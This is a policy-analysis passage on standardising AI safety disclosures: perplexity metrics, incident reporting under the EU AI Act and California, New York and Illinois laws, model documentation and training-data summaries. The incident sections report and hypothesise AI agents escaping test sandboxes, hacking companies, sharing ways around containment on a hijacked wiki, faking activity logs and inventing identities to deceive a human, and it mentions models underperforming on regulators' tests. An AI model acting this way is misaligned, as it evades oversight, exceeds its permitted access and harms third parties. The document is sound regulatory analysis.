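Companies can report their emissions in tonnes, but AI developers have no common unit for a model's abilities or dangers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could be used to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

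Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so a lower figure means better prediction. If a model always gave the correct next token a probability of one in 16, its perplexity would be 16.

Even this simple measure needs rules. Developers have to use the same text, since some text is easier to predict, and the same unit, because models can divide the same text into different tokens. Suppose two models can each compress a 1,000-character passage into 800 bits, so they predict it equally well. If one divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, the first averages 4 bits per token and the second 3.2.

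First model: 800 ÷ 200 = 4 bits per token, and 2^4 = 16

Second model: 800 ÷ 250 = 3.2 bits per token, and 2^3.2 ≈ 9

The second model appears to be much better, but only because its tokens are shorter. Measured by character, both models need 0.8 bits.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But Kaplan argues that it has drawbacks as a basis for limits on AI development. It misses the abilities that models gain from reinforcement learning, and a limit based on it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. It is also easy to game, for example by training a model on the test text.

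Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence of how much the measure misses. It studied models that anyone can download and run, using an index that combines results from many tests of ability. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best of these models, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the best models gained ten points a year, models with no improvement in perplexity would still gain about five. Ivanov got similar results whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or other data, but isn't sure that they apply to the leading companies' private models.

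Two reports written a year apart could therefore give the same perplexity for models with quite different abilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one metric among several, which seems right. Developers could report it as background, as a company might report its electricity use alongside its emissions. It couldn't replace tests of particular dangers, since a model's general ability doesn't show whether its safeguards stop people from using it to attack a hospital.

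Still, in this exchange two competitors published, within two weeks of each other, figures that companies rarely share. Kaplan also offered to work with others on shared measures. But neither company had to publish anything, and either could stop.

### A short common core

Bogen and her co-authors suggest that the OECD set minimum expectations for each answer. Their examples include how a company ranks its risks, whether its safety teams are independent of its product teams, and who decides in high-risk cases. This information would help customers choose a supplier. But nearly all of the examples concern governance, which is also where companies that supported the TCFD added most of their climate text. Bogen and her co-authors also recommend adding quantitative measurements, which probably matter more for frontier models.

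The differences between reports suggest a core of five items, which a developer would report for each severe risk that it tests.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The threshold, whether it concerns ability or expected harm, and what the developer compares the model with | The same model can cross one company's threshold and not another's |
| The result of a shared test with a fixed number of attempts, time limit and set of tools | It is the only result that readers can compare directly |
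| The strongest result from the developer's own tests, and how much effort it took | Real attackers won't stop at the fixed limit |
| Whether safeguards were on during each test, and which ones are in use now | Companies often mix existing and planned measures |
| The conclusion, and what result would have changed it | Readers can check whether the conclusion follows from the tests |

Asking for both a fixed-effort result and a best-effort one follows a compromise in climate reporting. IFRS S2 requires companies to report a standard figure for emissions from electricity, along with details of their own energy contracts. The figure makes companies easier to compare, and the details show how each one differs. Similarly, Alder and Birch would get the same score on the shared test, and Birch could report its ten attempts without looking more reckless than Alder.

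Jurisdictions could then add what they need. The EU could ask for effects on fundamental rights and keep sensitive test details with the AI Office, Illinois could require an audit, and the OECD could continue asking about watermarks and social benefits. These additions should stay separate from the core so that readers can find it easily. HAIP 2.0 would be a reasonable place to try this approach, because its form already has a separate role for model developers and its answers are public.

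Developers might resist comparison. Participants in the first HAIP round strongly opposed any ranking of reports, because they thought it would penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. A fixed-effort test reduces the penalty for honesty, but companies with weaker results may still stay out of a voluntary scheme. Publishing exact scores could also help criminals choose a model for an attack. For some risks, developers could publish a broad band and give the exact score to the AI Office or a state agency.

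### Fixing the format too early

A common format can become outdated quickly. The 2025 HAIP questionnaire didn't mention AI agents, and by the following year 26 of the 31 reporting organisations built or used them. If governments had written the 2025 questions into law, they would have needed to amend it to ask about a technology that most participants already had.

A shared test becomes outdated sooner than the question it is meant to answer. Once every leading model solves nearly all of its tasks, the results no longer distinguish the models. Developers may also train their models to do well on a test that regulators are known to use, or to do badly on it if it measures dangerous abilities. Some researchers oppose standardised ESG ratings for similar reasons.

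Waiting also has drawbacks. The first HAIP reports can't be made comparable, because most developers didn't record what they would need to disclose. In 2017 the TCFD let companies choose their own metrics, and the ISSB filled in much of the detail only six years later. AI developers release new models far more often than factories replace furnaces, so six years of reports that can't be compared would cover many generations of models.

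A demanding format could also fail if no developer meets it. When researchers checked model reports against STREAM's criteria for chemical and biological tests, none met them. A long list of legal requirements might have the same result, leaving readers unable to tell which developers had missed something important.

Regulators could deal with much of this by keeping the five items unchanged for several years and giving each shared test an expiry date. When a new test replaces an old one, developers could run both on the same models for a year. If a model solves 90% of the old tasks and 30% of the new ones, readers can see how the two scales relate and still compare that model with earlier ones. Statisticians do something similar when they change the basket of goods behind a price index. Developers would have to do some extra testing in each year of change, and somebody would have to write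 the new tests and keep them secret until developers ran them.

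## Can one AI incident report serve several authorities?

Safety frameworks and model reports mostly cover what a model might do. When something goes wrong, the developer may also have to file an incident report, sometimes with authorities in several jurisdictions.

Sustainability reports are a weak guide here. A company publishes its climate figures once a year, after months of collecting data. An incident report is often due within days of the event, before the company understands what happened. At that point speed matters more than comparability, because an official who learns that an AI agent has broken into one hospital's network can warn other hospitals even if the report is incomplete.

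Incident reports are also often confidential, because they may describe a weakness that criminals could still use. An investor in Tokyo can download a climate report that a company published in London, but an official in California can't read a confidential incident report that a developer sent to Brussels unless someone has permission to pass it on.

### How banks report one failure to several regulators

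Finance offers a closer precedent. Banks must report cyberattacks and serious system failures to regulators, and regulators in different countries developed their own forms. The Financial Stability Board's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) is a common form that regulators can use instead. The board also set up the TCFD.

FIRE has 87 items in four groups: who is reporting and to whom, what happened, what harm it did, and what caused it and how the bank will respond. A regulator that adopts the form in full must require 48 of the items at some stage and can leave out the other 39. FIRE sets no common trigger or deadline, so one regulator can require a report after an hour's disruption and another after a day, using the same form. Regulators can also adopt only part of it or ignore it.

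A bank reports in up to three phases: an initial report, intermediate updates and a final report. The first requires little information, so that staff can concentrate on fixing the problem. Suppose a bank's payment system fails in Britain and Spain:

1. On Monday the failure meets the British regulator's test for reporting, and the bank sends an initial report.
2. On Tuesday it meets the Spanish regulator's test. The bank sends an initial report to Spain, with a field showing that the British regulator already has one.
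3. On Wednesday the bank sends a single update to both.
4. The British regulator forwards the update to the Irish one, with which it has a sharing agreement. The Irish regulator can see who forwarded it.

Every report carries the bank's own reference number for the incident, so nobody should count the same failure twice. The bank can send one report to several regulators only when they are all at the same phase, which is why Spain needed its own initial report.

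FIRE also separates events from causes. Many older forms listed "phishing" as a type of incident, but phishing is a way of getting into a system, and the resulting event might be a data breach. The same distinction could help an AI developer, which may know on the first day that an agent has entered another company's system but need weeks to work out whether the agent got out because of a badly configured network or its own deception.

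Unlike the ISSB, the Financial Stability Board discourages local additions, and a regulator that aligns fully with FIRE adds none. This makes sense because a company has months to write an extra chapter of its climate report for one country, while staff fighting a cyberattack don't have that much time.

More than 80% of the items in FIRE, the Financial Stability Board's incident reporting form, needed little or moderate effort to design, which suggests that regulators can agree on questions fairly easily. The board did not try to standardize reporting triggers and deadlines, which are where AI laws differ most. It plans a workshop in 2027 to find out how the form has worked.

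### What counts as an AI incident

The EU requires reports of "serious incidents" and the three American states require reports of "critical safety incidents".

| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Four kinds of event, listed below | As in California | As in California |
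| First report | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | As in California | As in California |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
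| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests | As in California | As in California |

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In the three states, a developer may amend its first report but does not have to follow it up.

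State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

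The first three kinds all require harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft as the first kind only if it led to an injury. Under the EU Code, the developer would have five days to report the same theft as a cybersecurity breach. In the states, an escape that destroyed $900 million of equipment but injured no one would also fall outside the first three kinds, because the damage is below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk.

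The fourth kind requires no harm, but its definition covers both the event and its cause. A developer can't tell whether it has anything to report until it knows that the model deceived it, and perhaps why. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period may therefore start weeks after the event.

### The OECD's form

The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a common form for all AI incidents, not just those involving frontier models. It starts with 88 possible questions from four sources, including a database of AI harms and the OECD's portal for product recalls. It keeps the ten that appear in at least three of the sources and adds 19 others, for a total of 29.

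Seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system was related to it, for example as its direct cause
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm, such as physical, economic or environmental

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation that developed it are optional. That suits a form that anyone can fill in, since a patient harmed by a hospital's software may not know which model it runs on. But all three states require a date, so a report with only the OECD's mandatory items would be incomplete in each of them.

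The OECD distinguishes an incident, which leads to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly do so. The same form can record both, so it also covers near misses, which most of the state definitions leave out.

Perset and her co-authors wanted countries to agree on a form before setting up their own reporting systems, because changing the systems later would be costly. They encouraged national authorities to try the form. No government appears to have adopted it as of early December 2026, and in the meantime the EU and three American states have written their own requirements.

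The OECD also runs a public monitor that finds AI incidents in news articles, and planned to let people submit reports there using the form. News articles are a poor substitute for reports from developers. One entry, OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026), covers officials' warnings about escapes that had already happened, but the monitor classed it as a hazard because the article was mainly about future risks.

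### One escape under four laws

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, is testing how well its agent can hack inside a closed network. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, staff discover that the agent has found a way onto the internet, entered a logistics company's system and copied some files. Nobody is hurt and the damage is slight. Alder already sells the agent's model in Europe, and the model exceeds every compute threshold.

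In the simplest version, the agent used a gap that Alder had left open by mistake. In a worse version, it also faked its activity logs so Alder wouldn't notice, and staff discover this the same morning.

| Authority | Agent used an open gap | Agent also faked its logs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Probably a serious incident. Report due Saturday 6 March | As in the simplest version |
| California | Not reportable | Possibly reportable. Due Tuesday 16 March |
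| New York | Not reportable | Possibly reportable. Due 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| Illinois | Not reportable | Possibly reportable. Due 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |

The EU case is unclear because the AI Act's definition doesn't mention break-ins. The intrusion would count only if it caused one of the listed harms, for instance by exposing personal data in breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly covers cyberattacks. Alder could argue that a brief intrusion isn't serious, though a cautious company would probably report it.

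The simplest version of the incident meets no part of the three states' definition. Nobody stole the weights or was injured, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent deceived no one. Alder may still report it to the states voluntarily.

Faked logs could meet the fourth part of the definition. Alder would have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and two honest companies could answer differently. Alder might also argue that its hacking test was meant to bring out this behaviour, but that argument would be weak if the test was about breaking into networks rather than deceiving Alder.

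If the intrusion had instead shut down a hospital's computers and injured one patient, Alder would have lost control of a model and caused an injury as a result. It would have had to report this in all three states, even with no deception and only one victim rather than more than 50.

In the simplest version, then, officials in Brussels would learn that an American company's agent had broken into another company, possibly also American, but officials in California might not. If the logistics company is in the EU and the files contained personal data, it would also normally have 72 hours to tell its data protection authority.

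### The escapes of 2026

Alder's case resembles several that developers disclosed in 2026. In July, OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a confined test environment and reached the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that they had also hacked another company. Days later, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Foo (2026), both companies had briefed the European Commission before going public, and an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* has since named Google and Meta among the companies whose agents left their test environments.

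On 4 September, researchers reported a second OpenAI case, in which the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. The agents used it to swap answers to test questions and share ways of getting round their containment, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the takeover happened in the spring, that the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent its report. A long gap between the takeover and the report wouldn't prove that the report was late, because the Code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

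The public can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic also reported these events to California, because reports to the state are confidential. Based on the public facts, SB 53 didn't clearly require them to. The wiki incident comes closest to requiring a report, since the agents were sharing ways around OpenAI's controls, but that isn't necessarily the same as deceiving OpenAI. California's first yearly summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed, is due from 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's in 2029.

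Another case shows how narrow the deception clause is. The UK's AI Security Institute put agents through a fictional hacking scenario 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs, Euronext reported in August. In the worst, one of Anthropic's agents wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human to approve it. The institute found no real-world harm. The agent was apparently trying to deceive someone other than its developer, so the event would probably not count even under SB 53's no-harm clause.

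The EU's response has become more formal since July. Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor developers. On 4 December, Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market but excludes tests in real-world conditions. The Act's drafters don't seem to have considered closed tests that accidentally reach the real world, and whether the exemption applies to them may determine whether developers have to report such escapes at all.

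The investigations could also affect how willing companies are to report. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will always hold in practice. If a company briefs officials early and is then fined, others may interpret "serious" more narrowly. The Commission could reduce that risk by penalising poor containment or late reports and being more lenient with companies that report promptly.

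### One form, separate triggers

FIRE suggests a way for authorities to connect their AI incident rules without first agreeing on what an incident is. Developers would fill in one form, and each authority would keep its own reporting trigger and deadline. The authorities already ask for much of the same information.

| Item | Three states | EU Code | OECD form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Required | Required | Optional |
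| What happened | Required | Required | Required |
| Why the event meets the legal definition | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| Whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model | On the official form | Not listed | Not listed |
| Harm and who suffered it | Not listed | Required | Harm type required, victims optional |
| How the model was involved | Not listed | Required | Required |
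| Steps taken in response | Not listed | Required | Optional |
| Root cause | Not listed | Required | Optional questions on possible causes |

A report with everything the EU requires would need only two more answers to meet the states' requirements, but a state report is too short to meet the EU's.

In the version of Alder's case with the faked logs, Alder could fill in the form with what it knows by Thursday morning, tick the triggers it thinks apply in each place, and send it to New York and Illinois. It could send the same form to Brussels and California at the same time, even though their deadlines are later. All four would see the same incident number and list of recipients. Alder would send its later updates to all of them, although only the EU requires updates.

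The incident number would have to work differently from FIRE's. Under FIRE, a bank's own reference links its reports to each other but not to those of another company hit by the same event. The logistics company might report the break-in to a different authority under a different number. The first authority to hear of an incident could issue a number for both companies to use. Without a shared number, a researcher who added up the reports might count one escape as two attacks.

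Officials could avoid duplicates by forwarding reports, but the laws make that difficult. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase that could include foreign ones (New York State Senate, 2026). California's list covers its legislature, its governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", and the Illinois General Assembly wrote a similar list. Neither list mentions foreign governments, so a developer that wants Brussels to have its report would be safer sending it there directly. The equivalence clauses don't help either, because they accept only federal rules.

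A shared form would not make the definitions match. In the simplest version of Alder's case, the form would still go only to Brussels. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it lists how to sort incoming reports among the choices still to be made. A wider definition would bring in more near misses, but it would also give officials more reports to sort.

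One answer is to keep mandatory reporting narrow and add a voluntary channel for near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries and considers this combination, as well as whether reports should go to a regulator or another agency. In American aviation, airlines must report accidents, while pilots can report near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. An AI version could use the OECD's form, which has a box for hazards. The form would also suit the shared alerts about serious incidents that six countries and ten companies promised in the Paris Call in November 2026.

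California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents in confidence through the same portal as developers, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. But the state's law doesn't protect companies from penalties for what they reveal when they voluntarily report a near miss.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Some incidents require governments to talk to each other within hours. In September 2026, after a summit, the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

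If Alder's agent had entered a Chinese port's computers instead, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion from American addresses and might have taken it for an attack by the US government. Telling them that a company's test had gone wrong, which addresses were involved and when the company shut the agent down could have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding. That message would have needed only a few of FIRE's items, including an optional field for technical traces such as internet addresses, which Chinese engineers could have checked against their own records.

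Federal officials would first have to learn of the escape. Without a comprehensive federal AI law, they would depend mostly on what Alder volunteered or a state forwarded. California officials might not hear of the escape for 15 days, if Alder had to report it to them at all. A federal duty to report any intrusion into a foreign system within 24 hours, even one that injured nobody, would make the channel more useful.

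Trust is a harder problem because each government would know that the other could describe a deliberate attack as a test that went wrong. Technical traces can show which machines an agent used, but not whether anyone meant it to use them.

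## Can model documentation follow one format?

An official who receives an incident report will usually want to know what kind of model it concerns, what data the developer trained it on and how customers get access to it. Developers record facts like these in model documentation. The EU has had a standard form for this documentation since July 2025, so a single format is possible. The answers are still hard to compare, because developers choose how to measure some of the most important figures and the public never sees most of the answers.

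### From model cards to the Transparency Index

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each model, explaining what the model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A card for a skin cancer model, for example, would give its accuracy on lighter and darker skin.

Many developers now post cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, but they leave a lot out. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 cards, which found that fewer than half of the models on the site had a card and that developers rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards in more detail and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needs, but only about 20% covered interpretability, or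 how people can understand why the model gives a particular answer. Developers seem to fill in the parts that help other people run the model.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what large developers disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough detail. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct the record or publish more.

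The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers added several companies that scored poorly. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

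| Subject | Average share of items disclosed |
|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions in training | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Safeguards for companies and developers that use the model | 75% |

None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. Ten companies gave no information on the environmental impact of training.

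### The EU's form

The EU Code's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for much of the information that companies withhold. It has separate columns for the AI Office, national authorities, and companies that build the model into their own products.

| What the developer records | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, release dates and any earlier model it comes from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
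| Evidence that a copy of the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| General architecture, and types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Intended uses, acceptable use policy and suitable systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware, software and instructions for integration | No | No | Yes |
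| Design of the model and its training, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the developer processed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained the data and checked it for bias and illegal content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one | No |
| Training time | Days | A range | No |
| Computing power used in training | At least two significant figures | Nearest power of ten | No |
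| Energy used in training, and computing power needed to run the model | Yes | Yes | No |

The form also covers licences and distribution channels. Companies that build on the model receive a different version without having to ask. The AI Office has to request its part, give a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. It sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers fill in a form for each version of a model and keep it for ten years, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

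The form has no field for test results, which were the main point of the 2019 model card. A hospital could receive every item in the last column and still not know how accurate a model is for its patients. Developers of the most capable models report their tests for severe risks separately, in model reports. Companies that haven't signed the Code don't have to use the form, and Meta hadn't signed by late 2025.

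### The public summary of training data

All developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, whether or not they signed the Code, must publish a summary of their training data using the Commission's template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls this a "common minimal baseline". Its three sections cover the developer and model, the data sources, and the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the template asks for less detail about data the developer licensed.

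*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found five summaries, one of which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published none. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the count was 39 by early August, days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers, and 80 by early December. Some of the later summaries cover old models. The lab, where two of the paper's authors work, thinks that 46 other models still need one. The rise around the enforcement date resembles what happened in accounting, where common standards did little in countries that didn't strengthen enforcement.

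The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright holders. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus model got an A and an A+, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. In August, the lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, didn't say which edition, so a newspaper can't tell from the summaries whether a model learned from its articles.

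The lab grades according to its own view of which questions matter most, and it treats optional questions as required. Companies that use only licensed data also have an advantage, because the template requires less information from them. But the missing website names are a clear omission however the questions are weighted.

Blankvoort and colleagues attribute part of the unevenness to the template. It encourages written descriptions, so developers answered the same question in quite different forms, and the graders had trouble judging the answers consistently. Developers also publish their summaries in different places, so finding them took a lot of work. The researchers recommend more structured questions and a central website where developers would fill in and publish their summaries.

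### What one number needs

Even a single-number field can produce answers that readers can't compare. On the EU form, developers report the energy used in training in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. They can give estimates and are asked to describe their method, but the form doesn't specify which equipment or stages of the work to count.

Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, each train a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 2,400 hours. Each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts. Alder counts only the chips:

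10,000 × 0.7 kW × 2,400 hours = 16,800 MWh

Birch reads the meter for the whole data centre, where cooling and other equipment add 50%. It also counts its experiments before the final run, which used as much electricity again:

16,800 MWh × 1.5 × 2 = 50,400 MWh

Birch's figure is three times Alder's, although the two companies did the same work. The assumption about experiments is realistic, since IBM told the Index that it spent about $2 million searching for the best training settings for one model, as much as it spent on the final pretraining run.

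A standard would have to settle five things:

| What to settle | The choices | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Energy for training only, or also for serving customers | Training only |
| Which work counts | The final run only, or also later fine-tuning and experiments | The final run and fine-tuning, with experiments on a separate line |
| Which equipment counts | Chips only, or the whole data centre | The whole data centre |
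| Unit | Kilowatt-hours or megawatt-hours, and how much rounding | MWh, to two significant figures |
| Method | A meter reading, or an estimate from the chips' rated power | A meter reading where there is one, with estimates marked |

Under this rule, both companies would report 25,000 MWh for the final run and another 25,000 for experiments. The AI Act lets the Commission set measurement methods in a further legal act, and the form is written with such an act in mind.

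When converting energy use into emissions, a developer can also choose between using the average emissions of local grids and counting its purchases of renewable energy. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol leaves this choice to companies that buy electricity. Meta reported 1,999 tonnes of emissions from training its Llama 4 models by the first method and zero by the second.

The form also needs careful reading when one company adapts another's model. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the second company documents only its own changes. Its energy figure might be a thousandth of the original developer's, and a reader who missed the field naming the earlier model would think the second company had found a remarkably efficient way to train.

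### What machine-readable labels can do

Once a figure has a fixed definition, software can collect it from thousands of reports. Sustainability reporters do this with tags, which are standard computer-readable labels listed in a taxonomy. The IFRS Foundation's *Using the IFRS digital taxonomies* (2026) explains that each taxonomy entry has a description, properties and links to other entries. A company attaches the tag for gross Scope 1 emissions to its figure, together with the unit and the year, so an investor's software can find the number without interpreting the sentence around it. Companies can also tag passages of text and create their own tags for information that the taxonomy doesn't cover.

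The ISSB published its taxonomy in April 2024, ten months after its standards. The ISSB explains that governments can use the taxonomy as is, add tags for local requirements, or use it to tag the information their own standards share with the ISSB's. EFRAG wrote a separate taxonomy for the ESRS that works in much the same way. An investor who wants to combine European and ISSB reports still needs a mapping between the two sets of tags.

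Taxonomies also need regular updates. When the ISSB relaxed some of its emissions rules in December 2025, it had to propose matching new tags and took comments on them until 28 September 2026, according to BDO's *ISSB consults on digital taxonomy updates for GHG emissions disclosures*. In Europe, the Commission's July 2026 cuts removed many of the requirements that EFRAG had written tags for.

There is little direct evidence that tags save readers of sustainability reports time or prevent errors. XBRL International, which promotes tagging, argues that they do. So does *Digitalising climate and sustainability data*, published by the think tank OMFIF, which adds that investors often can't compare digital data with confidence even within one country. Neither gives a measurement. Tomar's estimate that it took 50 to 100 hours to work out who owned the American factories gives some idea of how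 much time readers lose to poorly labelled data. A standard company identifier would have removed much of that work.

AI may have weakened the case for tags, because software can now read ordinary text. Wan and colleagues spent weeks looking for information about the six companies that hadn't submitted their own reports, and gave the same job to an AI agent. The agent found more than the researchers did on an average of 13 indicators per company, and less on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that only experts could weed out, though newer agents would probably do better. But if Alder's report doesn't state whether 16,800 MWh includes cooling, no software can work that out from the report.

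Tags don't help with blank fields either. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) studied machine-readable lists of what goes into AI models, which software generated from Hugging Face pages. Nearly all the lists identified the model, but information on datasets, limitations, safety and environmental impact was often missing because the developers hadn't written it down.

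For AI, it would make sense to begin tagging with the parts of the EU form that companies building on a model receive. Most are names, dates, ranges and tick-boxes, so they would be easy to tag. A software company that uses ten models from six developers could load all ten forms and get an alert when one of them changed. Tags for energy and computing power should wait until the Commission has decided how to measure them, or the tags will make figures look comparable when they aren't.

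### Trade secrets, security and the public

Developers have reasons to keep documentation private. Rivals could learn from their choice of data or training method, and copyright holders could use a list of sources in court. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Detailed descriptions of safeguards could also help attackers.

Some of these concerns extend to figures that look harmless. A competitor that knew Alder's energy figure and its type of chip could work out how long the chips had run:

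16,800 MWh ÷ 0.7 kW = 24 million chip-hours

A national authority could use a model's energy figure to estimate the computing power behind the model. The EU form does not account for this. National authorities receive the computing power rounded to the nearest power of ten, but they receive the same precise energy figure as the AI Office.

However, companies in similar positions make very different choices about what to disclose, so secrecy can't be as necessary as some of them suggest. IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, though that model cost only about $10 million and IBM may have had less to lose than the developer of a frontier model. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The copyright argument for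 secrecy is weaker still, because the EU created the public summary partly so that copyright holders could enforce their rights.

Private disclosure also has drawbacks. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly send information to officials privately, which can't build trust the way public reports can. Regulators may also struggle to judge private documents if each developer defines its terms differently. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes a public list of the decisions behind a developer's safety claims, such as when it stops testing, but would not require developers to make any particular decision.

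Developers could publish the form's rougher figures with little commercial harm. For computing power, they could give the public a range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, and give the exact figure only to the AI Office. Rivals would learn little from a tenfold range, but outsiders could check which models pass the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws instead of guessing, as they do now.

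## Who checks what companies report?

Even if every AI developer published its computing power in the same format, a regulator might still not know whether the figures were right. Independent professionals often provide assurance on sustainability reports. AI developers have also started to let outsiders examine their safety claims, but those outsiders have no agreed rules on what to check or how much they need to see.

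### Two levels of assurance

Reasonable assurance is the level auditors give on a company's annual accounts. Limited assurance matches the lighter review they sometimes do instead, according to *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes auditing standards.

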